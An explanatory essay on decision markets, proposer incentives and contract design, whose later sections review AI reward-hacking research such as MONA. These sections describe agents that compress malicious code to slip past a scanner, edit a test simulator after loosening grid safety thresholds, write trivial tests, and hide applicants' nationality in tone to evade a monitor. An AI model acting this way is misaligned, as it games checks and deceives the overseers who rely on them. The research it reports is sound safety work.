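In 2025, Optimism, a collective that governs a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared a decision market with a committee. The market and Optimism's Grants Council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase total value locked, the dollar value of the assets that users deposit in a project. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. Optimism explained beforehand that forecasters would buy "UP" tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and "DOWN" tokens if they thought it was too high.

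The forecasters traded with play money, so they could not lose real money, but the best of them would receive OP at the end. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots.

The forecasts for the five winners totaled about $239 million of growth, which was far too high. A commenter on the findings put the actual growth at about $31 million, and Optimism agrees that the forecasts were about $200 million too high. The top-ranked project, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and ended with no value locked on the Superchain.

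The ranking did better than the amounts. The market and the council agreed on two projects, including Rocket Pool. Together, the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The market picked the two fastest-growing projects but also the worst performer that either side selected. Because the two sides differed on only three picks each, this is weak evidence that the market chose better.

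Optimism suggests that play money encouraged inflated forecasts because traders lost no real money on wrong bets, and that some traders may have been trying to influence the grants. The prizes may have made this worse. Under the rules in Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), 75% of the reward depended on percentage profit and 25% on total profit. When only the best results earn anything, forecasters can gain more by betting on a long shot than by betting on their honest estimate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites research showing that winner-take-all prizes push contestants towards extreme forecasts.

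The comparison also had problems. A Grants Council member objected that the council had received little more than a list of names, without the usual details of what each project would do with the money. The member also argued that choosing projects at random would have been a better control. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal application process.

It is also unclear how much the grants achieved. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the five funded projects with the other 17, using 8,514 daily observations. Funded projects grew more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for their earlier growth. The market may have been good at finding projects that would have grown anyway, but the sample is too small to settle the question. There is a wider dispute about whether conditional prices can show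 what a decision causes.

The fifth project's market price was 0.41237 and the sixth's was 0.41201, so a very small trade could have moved the grant from the fifth to the sixth.

### Markets with real money

The Uniswap Foundation ran a smaller trial with real money in July 2025. In the foundation's account (Geer, 2025), four lending projects competed for one $100,000 grant. Each project had one market on its total value locked if funded and another on its total value locked if not funded, and the project with the largest difference between the two won. This was a better question to bet on than Optimism's, because the difference estimates how much the grant would add.

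Over five days, 29 forecasters traded a little more than $70,000, and the grant went to a project called Morpho. Its value locked averaged $207 million over the next 30 days, 11.8% above expectations. That is encouraging for the forecast of how Morpho would do with the grant, but the forecast of how it would do without the grant could not be tested. An artificially low forecast without the grant would have helped Morpho just as much as a high forecast with it. The prize was also larger than the total amount traded, and Geer warns that future markets need stronger protection against insider bias.

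MetaDAO has run decision markets for longer, using them for its own decisions since November 2023. It also provides them to other organizations on the Solana blockchain. A report reposted by Coinlive in 2025 counted 62 markets across nine organizations, including MetaDAO. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* reports that a MetaDAO market once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes. Another organization, mtnCapital, lost momentum, used a market to approve its own liquidation, and refunded its holders. Both decisions were consequential, and a committee of insiders might have resisted them.

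The system grew quickly in late 2025. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six token launches that quarter, compared with one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO also began moving part of each new project's trading funds into its decision markets, which makes prices harder to manipulate. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* by Galaxy, a digital-asset investment company. That figure is the money the markets control, not the amount traders stake. None of these counts measures whether the decisions were good.

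### Can manipulators make prices better?

Hanson argues that manipulation should attract people who profit from correcting it. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he concedes that a manipulator's purchases can raise a price if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. But traders who expect manipulators also expect to win money from them, so they trade more and do more research, which makes prices more accurate on average.

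*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) takes a standard model of trading and adds a trader who wants the price to be close to a private target. If the other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value has no effect on prices. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it raises the profits of informed traders. In the model, it therefore doesn't matter that everybody expects a proposer to push up its own plan's price, since the other traders allow for that. Hanson says that laboratory experiments support the theory, but that it isn't "an absolute guarantee".

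Field evidence is less favorable. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on the website Manifold to have their prices pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within a week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

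Markets with more traders, more trading or a matching market on another website resisted manipulation better. A market on a new factory plan would probably have few traders and no matching market. The experiment's pushes were small enough to look plausible, and the effects of larger ones might not last as long. But in a close contest, a 5-point push could be enough to change which plan is chosen.

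Prediction markets such as Manifold's usually pay out regardless of the price, but a decision market cancels bets on plans that aren't chosen. The extra research that Hanson and Oprea expect is therefore less rewarding in a decision market, where proposers have the strongest reason to manipulate the price.

### The case for a gatekeeper

An August 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes several ways for a proposer to get a bad plan through a market based on a DAO's token. The simplest is to buy enough pass-tokens to keep the price above the threshold. This is profitable if the plan transfers more money to the proposer than they lose on the tokens. Other holders could stop this by selling pass-tokens, but an ordinary holder who sells gives up the DAO's token if the plan passes, so someone who thinks the plan is slightly harmful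 may prefer to keep the token.

Other methods change the plan's value or hide it. A proposer can promise useful work but intend to do it only if opposing traders make propping up the price more expensive than doing the work. It can leave out important details, so that skeptics don't bet against the plan in case those details are good. It can also threaten to damage the organization if the plan is rejected. The threat lowers the fail price, so the market correctly predicts that passing the plan is better.

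These tactics are a problem for Hanson and Oprea's argument, which relies on informed traders who profit by learning what an asset is really worth. A proposer that can decide later whether to do the work has some control over that value, and other traders can't find out about a decision it hasn't made yet.

Some remedies change the market, such as letting people who don't hold the token bet against a plan, or carrying out some plans at random. Others need someone to reject vague proposals, insist on enforceable contracts and punish threats. The post concludes that such markets can't be both safe and fully open, and that reviewers could abuse their position by approving their own bad proposals and blocking good ones. Its writer knows of no defense besides a reviewer that covers all these cases, but doesn't claim to prove that none exists.

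A commenter thought the danger was mostly theoretical. They argued that if a DAO approved a plan that extracts 1% or 2% of its value, holders would infer that it might approve others like it and value the token perhaps 5% or 10% lower. That would lower the pass price and make the plan harder to get through. The post's writer replied that approving one such plan doesn't make the next one pass, and that some holders would keep their tokens even after a drop of that size. The reply seems right about holders who rarely trade, but neither of them tested how large the discount would be.

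Existing markets have gatekeepers. Optimism's growth team recommended the projects that took part in its contest. Blockworks reports that any three of MetaDAO's six designated key holders can remove or cancel proposals. A reviewer who reads proposals can be persuaded, so a proposer that writes well regains some of its advantage. But the reviewer only has to check whether a contract commits the proposer to do the work, which is easier than estimating how much the work will be worth.

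### AI on both sides of the trade

Researchers have begun to use language models as traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) has three of them trade for six rounds in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. In one example, they bet on whether a company's profits will exceed a million. The answer is yes if at least two of three statements are true, such as one about the company's sales in one country. The models get some public and some private information, which the market should combine. This tests how well they pool information about a fixed question. The price doesn't decide anything, so no trader has a plan to promote.

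AI traders could help with the shortage of participants in markets like Uniswap's, because a model can read every proposal and bet small amounts on each. But a market resists persuasion only if some traders disagree with the proposer and are willing to bet on that disagreement. If most traders are copies of one model, an argument that fools one is likely to fool the others, leaving few to bet against it.

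AI proposers could also make manipulation more common. In most of the methods the forum post describes, a proposer whose attempt fails loses only the fee and the effort of submitting a plan. A model can draft plans with very little effort, so keeping bad ones out would depend more on fees or reviewers.

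## Giving the proposer a share of the result

A decision-maker that uses weighted scores or betting markets is trying to get an honest forecast for every plan, including plans it will probably never run. If it only wants to know which plan to run, it can have one adviser recommend a plan, always follow the recommendation, and give the adviser a percentage of the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest this for the company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert who gets a percentage of the realized profit wants the more profitable investment, as the company does. The company also never has to run a plan it expects to do worse, as it would to test every forecast.

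A fixed percentage gives the expert no reason to say how large the profit will be, which the company may need to know to plan its budget. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make an adviser honest about both the best plan and its expected results. In their setting, the adviser recommends a plan and forecasts its results, and the decision-maker carries out that plan. A decision scoring rule is a formula that sets the adviser's payment based on the forecast and the observed result.

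### An adviser who prefers a certain failure

The obvious formula, a quadratic score for the forecast of the recommended plan, can reward the adviser more for recommending a bad plan than the best one. Suppose the best plan could end in any of *m* equally likely ways, while a bad plan is certain to end in one bad way. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a score equal to twice the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. An honest forecast for the best plan gives each result a probability of 1/*m*, so it always scores 2/*m* − 1/*m* = 1/*m*. An honest forecast for the bad plan scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the best plan has ten possible results, the adviser scores 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad one. Both forecasts are honest, so checking them against the results wouldn't reveal a problem.

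Choosing a different score doesn't help. Suppose two plans are worth the same on average to the decision-maker, but the adviser earns slightly more by recommending the first. A tiny improvement to the second plan makes it the better one, but the adviser still prefers the first. A payment that always makes the adviser recommend the best plan must therefore pay the same on average for any two plans with the same expected value.

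This leaves no way to reward details of the forecast beyond its expected value. Suppose plan X will certainly be worth 50 and plan Y is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Plan Z is a coin flip between X and Y, so it has a 25% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of 50 and a 25% chance of 100. All three have an expected value of 50, so an honest adviser earns the same average amount, *v*, for each. Since Z is a coin flip between X and Y, *v* is also the average of what Z's forecast would earn if reported for X and if reported for Y. Neither of those amounts can be more than *v*, because lying would then beat honesty, so both must equal *v*. An adviser who knows that X is certain to be worth 50 can therefore report Z's forecast and lose nothing.

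Apart from edge cases, the decision-maker can reward an adviser for naming the best plan and its expected value, but not for reporting how much the results might vary or how likely an accident is. This limit doesn't matter if a plan can only succeed or fail, because the expected value then determines the probability of success. The decision-maker can also score the adviser's predictions of information that will be seen before the choice, because the recommendation doesn't affect that information.

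A decision-maker that dislikes uncertainty can use a different payment. Chen and colleagues prove that a single adviser can have an incentive to recommend the preferred plan whenever a convex function of the forecast can represent the decision-maker's preferences. Expected value minus *k* times the variance is such a function. Putting it into their construction gives the payment

result − *k* × (result − forecast)²,

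where the forecast is the expected result. An honest adviser earns the expected value minus *k* times the variance, so it recommends the plan that this decision-maker wants. If the decision-maker cares only about the average, the same payment makes the adviser too cautious. With *k* = 0.5, the adviser would prefer a plan that is certain to be worth 0.8 to one with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, because the second would earn it only 0.5.

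### Buying shares at a rising price

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the payments that work all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. Each share pays, for example, $1 for every unit of value the decision-maker gets. The price rises with each additional share, and the adviser buys until the price exceeds the payout it expects. The number of shares it buys reveals how much value it expects from the plan. Owning shares also makes the adviser want the decision-maker to run the best plan. The prices must be the same for every plan, or the adviser could recommend a worse plan because its shares were cheaper.

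In the simplest version, the price of the next sliver of a share equals the number of shares that the adviser already has. An adviser that claims an expected value of μ̂ buys μ̂ shares, which cost μ̂²/2 in total. If the realized value is *y*, its payment is

μ̂*y* − μ̂²/2.

If a plan's true expected value is μ, an adviser who reports μ̂ instead receives (μ̂ − μ)²/2 less reward on average. The table applies this formula to the running example, in which plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.4.

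| Recommended plan and claimed value | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 0.6 (honest) | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| B, 0.4 (honest) | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| B, 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.19 | 0.058 |
| B, 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.41 | −0.045 |

An adviser that can recommend either plan does best by recommending A and claiming 0.6. The decision-maker then pays the adviser 0.18 of the 0.6 it expects to gain. It could pay a tenth as much, because scaling every payment by the same factor doesn't change which report is best for the adviser.

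### Rivals with one plan each

Rival proposers are in a different position because each can offer only its own plan. Suppose B's proposer earns nothing when the decision-maker runs plan A. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't consider this case, but the result follows from their formula. If B's proposer honestly claims 0.4, it loses to A and earns 0. If it claims 0.61, plan B runs and the proposer earns 0.61 × 0.4 − 0.61²/2, or about 0.058. It loses money on the last shares it buys but gains more on the cheaper ones. The formula is half of Othman and Sandholm's score, so the claims inflate to the same point as before, just above 0.8.

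With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer pay each one for the result of whichever recommendation the decision-maker follows. In one design, the decision-maker takes a majority vote, and even the outvoted experts are paid based on the result. Suppose each proposer in the running example gets a tenth of whatever the decision-maker gains. Both proposers earn 0.06 on average if plan A runs, but B's proposer earns only 0.04 if it gets its own plan chosen by claiming 0.61. B's proposer therefore has a reason to let the better plan win and to point out improvements to it.

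The drawback is that the decision-maker also pays proposers whose plans it rejects. A's proposer would earn 0.04 from plan B even if it hadn't drafted plan A, so drafting plan A earns it only 0.02 more, a tenth of the 0.2 that the plan adds. This gives it some incentive to draft a better plan, but only a third of what it would have if only the winner got a share. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that, unlike a prediction market, such a scheme can't pay experts according to how much their reports change the forecast. They suggest deciding in advance how many shares each expert gets, based on how much its information is likely to be worth.

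They also prove that when any expert might know anything about any plan, no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, which rules out short-selling. For example, a trader who has bet against plan B earns nothing unless B runs, so it wants B to run even if B is the worse plan.

The proof doesn't apply if the decision-maker knows that each proposer has information only about its own plan. The decision-maker could then auction a tenth of the result. The proposer with the highest claim wins and pays a tenth of the second-highest claim. If both are honest, A's proposer expects to receive 0.06 and pays 0.04, so it gains 0.02. If B's proposer claims 0.61, it expects to receive 0.04 and pays 0.06, so it loses 0.02. Neither can gain by lying, although B's proposer could claim 0.59 without loss and make A's proposer pay more. A's proposer also owes 0.04 even if its plan fails, so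 it must be able to absorb a loss. Neither proposer earns anything by reporting a flaw in the other's plan.

### How large a share

Economists call a payment of a fixed share a linear contract, and one argument for it doesn't depend on forecasts. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent could take and judges a contract by its worst case. Suppose the agent gets one-third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 on average. Whatever else the agent can do, it will choose an action that earns it at least 400 on average. The principal keeps twice as much as it pays, so it can expect at least 800. Carroll proves that the best linear contract guarantees the principal at least as much as any other contract without randomization.

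A flat bonus of 400 for producing at least 900 gives less protection. If the agent finds an easier way to produce exactly 900, it still collects the full bonus and the principal keeps only 500. This matters for AI proposers because a decision-maker probably can't list every plan a capable model could think of.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that linear contracts also do well when the principal knows the average result of each action but not how much the results vary. The average payment under a linear contract depends only on the average result, so the variation doesn't matter. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends this to results with several measured parts, each of which could have its own rate.

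Drawing the share at random can improve the guarantee further. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) proves that it can whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, and *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) finds that the improvement can be arbitrarily large. However, randomizing only helps a principal who believes that it protects against the worst case.

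The size of the share matters when good advice is expensive to produce. If an adviser already has the information, a trillionth of the profit would be enough in theory to make it honest. But if it had to spend $300,000 on research that would add $1 million to the expected profit, it would do the research for half of the profit but not for a tenth. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) finds the contract that loses the least in the worst case, compared with a principal who knows everything and controls the experts. This contract gives a single expert half of the profit, or each of *n* experts 1/(*n* + 1). Contracts that also reward forecasts do no better in the worst case.

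Giving experts a share of the result is expensive. Two experts get a third each, which leaves a third for the principal. The principal can keep more if it has more information about the experts. If two experts have access to the same information at the same cost, and either both need to do research or one of them is redundant, the best contract gives 40% to one and 20% to the other.

### Gains without losses

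Carroll assumes that output is never below zero, but real plans can cause damage. Suppose plan D has a 0.7 chance of a success worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of an accident that causes a loss of 100. It loses 29.3 on average. A proposer that gets a tenth of the gains and pays a tenth of the losses expects to lose 2.93 on plan D, so it won't propose it. If the proposer can't pay for losses, a condition economists call limited liability, it gets 0.1 after a success and 0 after an accident. It then expects to earn 0.07 from plan D, more than the 0.06 it would earn from plan A.

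This happens because a payment that shares gains but not losses is flat below zero and rises above it, so it is not linear. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) explains that when an agent's payment curves upward, the principal's remaining share curves downward, so the agent wants more variation in the results than the principal does. In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (2020), Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels study an agent that can add noise to its output for free without changing the average. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, a linear contract is the most profitable for the principal, because any upward curve would encourage gambling. In slides on the same work, they call taking a small chance of a very large loss an especially insidious way to game a contract. They quote Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, who said in 2009 that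 pay practices at some banks had led to excessive risk-taking.

The decision-maker could give the proposer a deposit and subtract losses from it. To cover a tenth of the loss from plan D's accident, the deposit would have to be 10, which is about 17 times what plan A is worth. A proposer that owns a share of the result may also want to quit if it learns that every plan would lose money, although this isn't a problem if the decision-maker can choose to do nothing.

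*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies the problem for an agent that decides whether to run a costly experiment, where a favorable result leads to a product launch. The principal can't charge the agent for harmful launches, so giving the agent a share of the value doesn't stop it from running wasteful experiments. The paper proposes a contract that combines a capped share with a launch bonus, a kind of selection reward. The bonus partly rewards luck, because noisy experiments sometimes favor a bad product.

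A proposer that dislikes risk has the opposite bias and may prefer a safe plan to a better but uncertain one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* describes a correction for forecasting scores that would also work for shares. If the decision-maker knows how much the proposer values each amount of money, it can choose payments whose value to the proposer rises in proportion to the result. For example, a proposer that values $*x* at √*x* would get the square of its share. But a decision-maker rarely knows this about a person, let alone an AI system.

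### Shares or scored forecasts

The decision-maker learns less from shares than from weighted scores, but with shares it can always run the plan it expects to be best. Shares also reward a proposer for having a good plan, which a forecasting score doesn't.

| | Shares in the result | Weighted forecast scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reports | The best plan and its expected value | Full forecasts for every plan |
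| Plans that must sometimes run | Only the recommended plan | Every plan |
| What the decision-maker must measure | The value of the result, as one number | Whatever the forecasts covered |
| Rival proposers | Everyone gets a share, or the winner buys one | Each earns a score for its own forecast |
| Financial risk | Losses that the proposer can't cover | Rare but very large payments |

Hudson's objection that the decision-maker has to specify what counts as a gain applies to shares, but the decision-maker only has to value the result that happened, and can do so after seeing it. With scored forecasts, it has to compare many possible results of each plan before choosing, which may be harder for a project like a factory. But if the decision-maker measures the result badly, shares encourage proposers to design plans around the bad measurement.

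The advantage of a smaller loss also depends on how much the proposer already knows. An adviser that knows plan A is better can recommend it, but a model that has to learn this from results must try both plans. The model would need about 48 runs of each before the gap between their average results reached twice its standard error. Running the worse plan 48 times would lose about 9.6, roughly as much as testing B's forecast with weighted scores.

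A decision-maker could also use both methods with different advisers. *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an example in which an expert who knows the best plan gets a share of the result, and a second expert earns a quadratic score for forecasting what that plan will do. The second expert can't overrule the first, so it can't steer the decision-maker towards a predictable plan. The decision-maker gets a full forecast without choosing at random, but only for the plan it has decided to run.

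### What a share means for an AI system

For a model in training, a share is a reward proportional to the measured result. The size of the share matters little, because doubling every reward doesn't change which plans get the highest reward. A developer can reward the model for the entire profit without giving up any of its own earnings.

Limited liability is also less of a problem, because a developer can assign a reward of −100 as easily as a reward of 1. But developers often restrict rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. If the range is −1 to 1, plan D earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as plan B, even though plan D loses 29.3 on average. Even without such a limit, the model learns to avoid only accidents that happen during training.

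Giving rival proposers a share of the result of whichever plan runs is easy in training, but it produces a weak signal because both get the same reward after each decision. The algorithm therefore needs many decisions to work out which proposer contributed more. Ideally, the winner's reward would be the result minus what the rival's plan would have achieved. Nobody knows that number, so the auction subtracts what the rival claimed its plan would achieve.

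Retroactive funding is a looser way to give proposers a share of the result. A funder pays for finished work according to how useful it turned out to be, instead of choosing among plans. Optimism has used this method alongside its ordinary grants. The funder doesn't need forecasts or a formula for success, and judging finished work is usually easier than judging a plan. But someone has to pay for the work in the meantime, so investors may end up choosing among the plans. A proposer can also profit by persuading the funder that its work was more useful than it was. And because the payment can't fall below zero, a harmful project earns the same as a useless one, which makes plans like D attractive.

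Contracts that pay AI agents for results have similar limits. In the Diagon market, the hiring agent can withhold half of the winner's bid, but it can't charge the winner for damage. The market also regularly removes its poorest agent, so an agent near the bottom has little to lose from a risky job, because a small loss would lead to its removal just as a large one would.

In most commercial arrangements, the company that provides the agent is the natural one to hold a share, because it has money to cover losses and can insure against accidents. For example, it could charge for each customer complaint that its agent resolves. But the contract affects the model's behavior only if the company also trains the model on those results. If it trains the model on customers' ratings of a plan instead, the model still learns to write plans that customers like.

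## Rewarding plans on advance judgment instead of results

A proposer with a share in the result gains from anything that raises the decision-maker's measurement of it, including methods the decision-maker would never have approved. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, imagine an agent that developers train to make money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can do this by emailing people ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch this. But if the developers penalize the agent whenever the scanner finds something and keep rewarding profit, a capable agent could learn to hide the attack by compressing the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

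Some AI safety researchers therefore propose setting the reward before there is a result. An overseer, who may be the decision-maker, judges whether each proposed step is a good idea, and that judgment is the reward. This also solves the problem of how to reward plans that nobody carries out, because an overseer can judge every plan.

### Hacks that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. It is harder to catch because an early step can look harmless while it weakens the check on a later one.

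Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that no expert understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Not understanding the move was harmless because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If a factory plan that no one understands scores well, either the plan is brilliant or it exploits a flaw in the measurement, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Developers usually fix reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice a problem, which doesn't help with hacks they can't detect.

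### How much a safe formula would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. In their model, a designer can't fully write down what they want, so the designer gives the agent an approximate formula. The agent knows its environment and chooses whatever maximizes the formula.

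For example, suppose a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, whereas an incompetent agent would have left the grid roughly as it was.

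Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best that an agent could do without any information, which is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The other is what happens when a very capable agent maximizes an arbitrary formula, which they expect to be far worse. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two. They prove that to stay above the threshold, the formula must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

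information ≥ *D* ÷ *a*

Here *a* is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. *D* measures how far the threshold is above the arbitrary-formula baseline and grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by *a* accounts for the designer having to identify many safe outcomes, since most will turn out to be unreachable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes of information per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

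The size of the bound depends heavily on these guesses. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-formula baseline is 0.01, and *a* is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a designer could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are far rarer than that baseline implies. Such rarity seems plausible for an agent that could rearrange the world, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

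The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem gives a bound of the same form when the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Human preferences are more regular than this, since people object to almost any outcome in which many people die. The proof further assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is achievable, and that the formula is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The assumption of a fixed formula fails when a decision-maker judges the value of a result after seeing it.

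Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting how hard the agent optimizes can make even a crude formula better than the uninformed baseline, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. Their results therefore support limiting capability as well as moving away from outcome rewards, but they don't prove that rewarding actions directly is safe.

### Ought's case for judging the process

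Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares two ways to train an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns which product launches and hires looked good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

Ought, a research organization, preferred the process-based adviser for two reasons. Some important tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, don't produce outcomes in time to learn from, and judging the process leaves AI systems no outcome measure to game. People already trust some plans without seeing similar ones succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and parts were well understood, although they hadn't watched similar telescopes succeed. The hard part is breaking a long task into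 short steps that each make sense on their own. Ought also conceded that developers can almost always do better on any one measure by training the whole system on it.

Process supervision has done best in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model (a model that scores another model's work) was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on each step of a solution instead of only on the final answer. OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold in other fields.

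Later work suggests that finding wrong steps is harder outside mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work. The models also got better at finding the first wrong step in records of AI agents' work, by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two reasoning models and 2.5 for a third. The gains were smaller than in mathematics because agents often fail by leaving something out rather than by taking a clearly wrong step. A plan's worst flaw may also be an omission. According to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), poor annotations can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

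The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that outcome rewards remain attractive where answers are easy to check, because they are reliable and take few resources. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) raises another problem with process supervision, which still judges text that the model wrote, and proposes checking agents against signals from outside systems.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

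Judging each step doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if the training algorithm adds up the scores. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the algorithm adds up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. An early action therefore gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible, including rewards from a hack.

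A myopic agent maximizes only the reward for its current step. It gains nothing by setting up a later hack, but it also has no reason to do useful preparation. MONA fixes this by adding the overseer's approval:

reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

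Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, so thorough and trivial tests each earn 0.1. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, earning 1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 either way, which removes the incentive to write trivial tests even though the overseer never noticed the problem.

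*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which step-by-step rewards always lead to the best final outcome. Every action with the highest total step reward must also be one of the best for the outcome. If an action that is worse for the outcome ties for the highest reward, the agent is indifferent between the tied actions and may choose the worse one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. They also show that ideal approval leads to the best possible policy. If approval instead reflects how well a given expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

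### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the coding example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write overly simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. In a comparison with ten training runs per method, it earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

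In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on its own summary. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The MONA model scored lower because it did not cheat by using nationality. It did about as well as possible without that information, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

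The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. The monitor therefore wasn't the main reason for the hiding, which weakens the experiment as evidence that penalties teach concealment.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original experiment's published data and a new test in which simple trained classifiers supply the approval.

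| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval comes from a policy that already does the task properly, which no overseer of a real project would have. The learned approval is more realistic, but Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

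Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Optimizing further ahead made cheating more likely, but the agent needed to do it to finish the task when approval was inaccurate. In a fourth environment, they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in auctions. The agents experimented with collusion but didn't settle on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

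### What the overseer may look at

Approval must not depend on what happened after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen model finish the task and using its result as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. The table lists their options for forming approval, from the safest to one equivalent to ordinary training.

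| Source of approval | What can still earn a reward |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps that look useful |
| A better predictor, such as a betting market | Hacks that the predictor expects to work |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Hacks that the overseer completes by accident |
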